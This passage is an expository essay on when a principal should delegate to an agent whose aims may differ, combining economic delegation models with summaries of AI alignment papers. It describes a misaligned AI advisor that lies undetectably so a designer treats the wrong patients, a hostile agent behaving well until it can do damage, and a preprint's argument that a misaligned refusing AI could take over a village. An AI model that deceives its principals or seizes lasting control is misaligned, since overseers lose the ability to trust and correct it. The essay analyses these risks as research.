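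This advantage can make up for a conflict of interest. Bob could keep a fee of up to about 1.23 per box, money Alice would rather have, and she would still gain by using him. Herrmann and colleagues add that delegation can make sense even if Bob tries to minimize her payoff, as long as his worst option is better than her best. If a hostile Bob had to open one of the two extra boxes for her, he would choose the one worth 2.5 on average, which is still better than anything she can reach.

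That is the same test as for a safe wish, so even knowing for certain that a granter is hostile doesn't always justify refusing it altogether. Refusal is justified when the granter can also bring about outcomes worse than the default, as a genie powerful enough to provide a fortune usually can.

Reach can also count against an agent with perfect values. If Bob's two extra boxes were both bad, he would leave them shut, so two of his five turns would bring Alice neither gain nor loss. His average would fall to 0.4, less than she gets by herself. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations as a situation that an AI system might bring about and a person would not. An honest and capable agent could negotiate as well as possible and still leave its principal worse off than if the negotiation had never begun.

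A principal who isn't sure whether to delegate can sometimes experiment. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation as a learning problem in which she tries both deciding and delegating, records the results, and gradually favours whichever has done better. In their preliminary simulations, the learner settled on the right policy in a variety of cases. They warn that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. It also works best if the agent's behaviour is stable, because a hostile granter could make the record misleading by behaving well until it had a chance to do real damage.

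### When the principal knows the agent's bias

Economists have studied delegation since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. In the classic models, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something different, and the principal knows how their preferences differ. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek analysed a principal who can't pay the agent according to what it does, and can only commit to a set of permitted decisions from which the agent picks its favourite. When their preferences are close enough, the best set is an interval, such as any sum up to a limit.

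In a standard example, an owner must set a budget. The right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and only the manager knows it. The owner's loss is the square of the gap, in millions, between the actual budget and the right one, and the manager always wants to spend b million too much. An owner who ignores the manager would choose half a million and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. If the manager can choose any budget, the owner loses b². The best upper limit on the budget is 1 − b million, which reduces the average loss to b² − (4/3)b³.

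| Manager's bias (b) | Owner decides alone | Complete freedom | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.4, delegation with a limit is still slightly better than not consulting the manager, but complete freedom is worse. At 0.5, even delegation with a limit has no value. The best limit is then half a million, and the manager wants to spend at least that much whatever the right budget is. The manager would therefore always choose the limit, so the owner learns nothing and might as well set the budget. In such a model, delegation has no value once the conflict is so large that the agent's knowledge no longer affects its choice in a way that helps the principal.

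Wouter Dessein (2002) compared delegating a decision to an agent with keeping the decision and asking the agent for advice. He found delegation better as long as the conflict of interest was not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) models a long-lived principal who deals with a series of agents, each of whom stays for one period. Letting agents decide up to a threshold is best when their bias is small, but keeping all decisions with the principal, which amounts to refusing the agents altogether, can also be optimal.

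Herrmann and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to assume the principal knows an AI system's bias, and the same is true of a genie's. Some economists do not make this assumption. Frankel's grading rules work even when the teacher's leniency is unknown. Tanner, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, also studied agents with unknown preferences and found conditions under which a simple cap is best whatever the principal believes about those preferences. Under other conditions, the principal does better by letting agents choose between a capped range and a set that allows more extreme decisions but forbids intermediate ones.

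#### A friend or an enemy

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, studied a case much closer to the genie problem. The AI system's goals are either identical to its designer's or exactly opposed, and the designer doesn't know which. The system advises on a treatment that 40 per cent of patients need. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without advice, the designer should treat nobody.

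The designer then gives the AI an extra fact about each patient that happens to separate the 40 per cent who need treatment from the 60 per cent who don't. An aligned AI reports this, and treating the right people is worth 0.4 per patient. A misaligned one reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer can't detect the lie, because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, which matches the medical records. A designer who acts on it treats exactly the wrong people, for a loss of 0.6 per patient. The threshold probability is therefore 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6.

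The designer can limit the damage by controlling how many patients the AI can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI receives a fact that separates 1 per cent of patients from the other 99, it can cause mistreatment of at most 1 per cent, but it can also help at most 1 per cent. For groups in which fewer than a third need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang show that the best and worst cases move together at a constant rate as the AI's influence grows. With these values, the trust required remains 1/2 at every level of influence because, as with wishes, the gain and the harm shrink in proportion.

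The designer can, however, treat groups of patients differently. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, the best policy is to stop relying on the AI for one group after another, until it has no influence over anyone. A designer can therefore reach a blanket refusal through a series of smaller ones, each justified by the stakes for the group it covers.

### A granter that can refuse

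So far only the wisher has been able to refuse. In *The Two Genie Game*, a preprint by Lewis-Sandy (2026), the granter can refuse too. The preprint describes a village with two genies. Westly enjoys being thanked and tells all the villagers that their wishes have come true. Eastly tries to minimize harm, and can respond to a wish by granting it, refusing it, asking the villager a question or proposing a different version. The genies stand for two designs of AI system, one that seeks approval and one that checks its actions for harm.

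Eastly estimates how much harm each option would do on four scales, for greed, ego, aggression and deceit. It gives less weight to harms in the more distant future, multiplies each scale by a weight, and adds up the results. Questions and revised proposals carry a growing penalty for delay, so Eastly eventually either grants a wish or refuses. Refusing carries no penalty and is always available. If H stands for the four harms of an option and λ for the four weights, the option Eastly finally chooses must therefore satisfy

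λ · H(chosen) ≤ λ · H(refusing).

By Eastly's own measure, then, the village never ends up worse off after a wish than if Eastly had done nothing or had granted the wish as the villager first stated it.

This guarantee covers only the weighted total. Harm can still rise on one scale if it falls enough on another, which matters if the village weighs the scales differently. In Lewis-Sandy's story, the villagers tell Eastly that they value honesty above everything else. Eastly then screens wishes carefully for deceit and grants greedy ones, which harm the community much later.

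Suppose that refusing a wish would leave 1 unit of harm from greed and 2 from deceit, while granting it would cause 9 from greed and 1 from deceit. If Eastly gives greed a weight of 0.1 and deceit a weight of 1, refusing scores 2.1 and granting scores 1.9, so Eastly grants the wish. If the villagers care equally about both, with a weight of 1 each, refusing scores 3 and granting scores 10.

Lewis-Sandy measures the disagreement as an angle between the two sets of weights. The guarantee carries over to the villagers' own values only while this angle is small. The largest angle allowed depends on how much Eastly's choice reduces harm by its own measure, compared with the size of the effects that this measure misses. In the example, Eastly's measured improvement is only 0.2 and the increase in greed is large, so Eastly's weights would have to be within about 1.4 degrees of the villagers' for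 the guarantee to hold. They are about 39 degrees apart. If Eastly revises a wish many times, small losses of this kind can also build up while its own score keeps improving.

The option to refuse is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Any agent that can refuse and always picks the best option by its own standard will never do worse, by that standard, than refusing. This is true even of a hostile granter, which would refuse only when no available outcome was worse for the wisher than the default. Lewis-Sandy excludes such granters by assuming that none of the weights is negative. The guarantee also depends on Eastly forecasting harm correctly. Eastly's power to refuse is most useful when its values and predictions are good and the villager is about to make a foolish wish.

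The preprint also argues that a misaligned Eastly could take over the village permanently. Once everyone uses it, nobody has recent experience of Westly to compare it with, and nothing in the model would lead the villagers to switch back. This part of the argument is weaker because it requires Eastly to be much more useful to individual villagers than Westly, yet Lewis-Sandy assumes earlier that Eastly never gives them more private benefit than Westly. The failure of the guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption.

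### Misjudging what an agent would choose

A principal who can't observe an agent's values has to guess what it would choose, and people may guess badly. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested this in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine choices about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy, with real payments. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) would make on behalf of a human user in the same problems and one new one. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer.

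| Problem | People's choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
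| Guess at two thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the participants' average prediction was much closer to their own choices than to GPT-4o's. In the first problem in the table, they even expected GPT-4o to bet more than they had, but it bet much less. GPT-4o was more generous than people expected and much less cooperative, so the errors made it look worse in some ways and better in others.

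Individual participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. GPT-4o had received the same instructions whoever was predicting, so the differing predictions couldn't all be right. The pattern also appeared in the new problem, which participants had never faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

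In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself works reasonably well with people, who on average are alike, but badly with an agent that isn't a person.

#### From wrong predictions to wrong delegation

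None of the participants had to decide whether to let the AI choose for them, so He and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out how such mistakes would affect that decision. In a simplified version, a person can act without studying a problem and lose 1 on average, lose some amount by studying it and then nothing more, or delegate to an AI and lose the square of its bias. If the bias is 4, a person who delegates loses 16, and no one who knew the bias would do it. But if the person notices only a fifth of the bias, which is roughly the most that participants noticed in the experiment, they expect to lose only 0.8², or 0.64, by delegating. They therefore delegate whenever they would lose more than that by studying the problem.

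In this model, a less biased AI can make people worse off. If the bias were 6, the same person would think it was 1.2 and expect a loss of 1.44 from using the AI, so they would keep the decision and lose at most 1. If the bias fell to 4, the AI would seem good enough to use, but using it would still be much worse than acting without it. A wisher could make the same mistake with a granter whose aims had moved closer to their own, but not close enough to justify handing over decisions.

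GPT-4o is now an old model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes is likely to last longer, because people with different tastes will still be trying to predict the same answer. Experience didn't seem to help much, since participants who used AI tools at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than the others, and neither did those who paid for a subscription.
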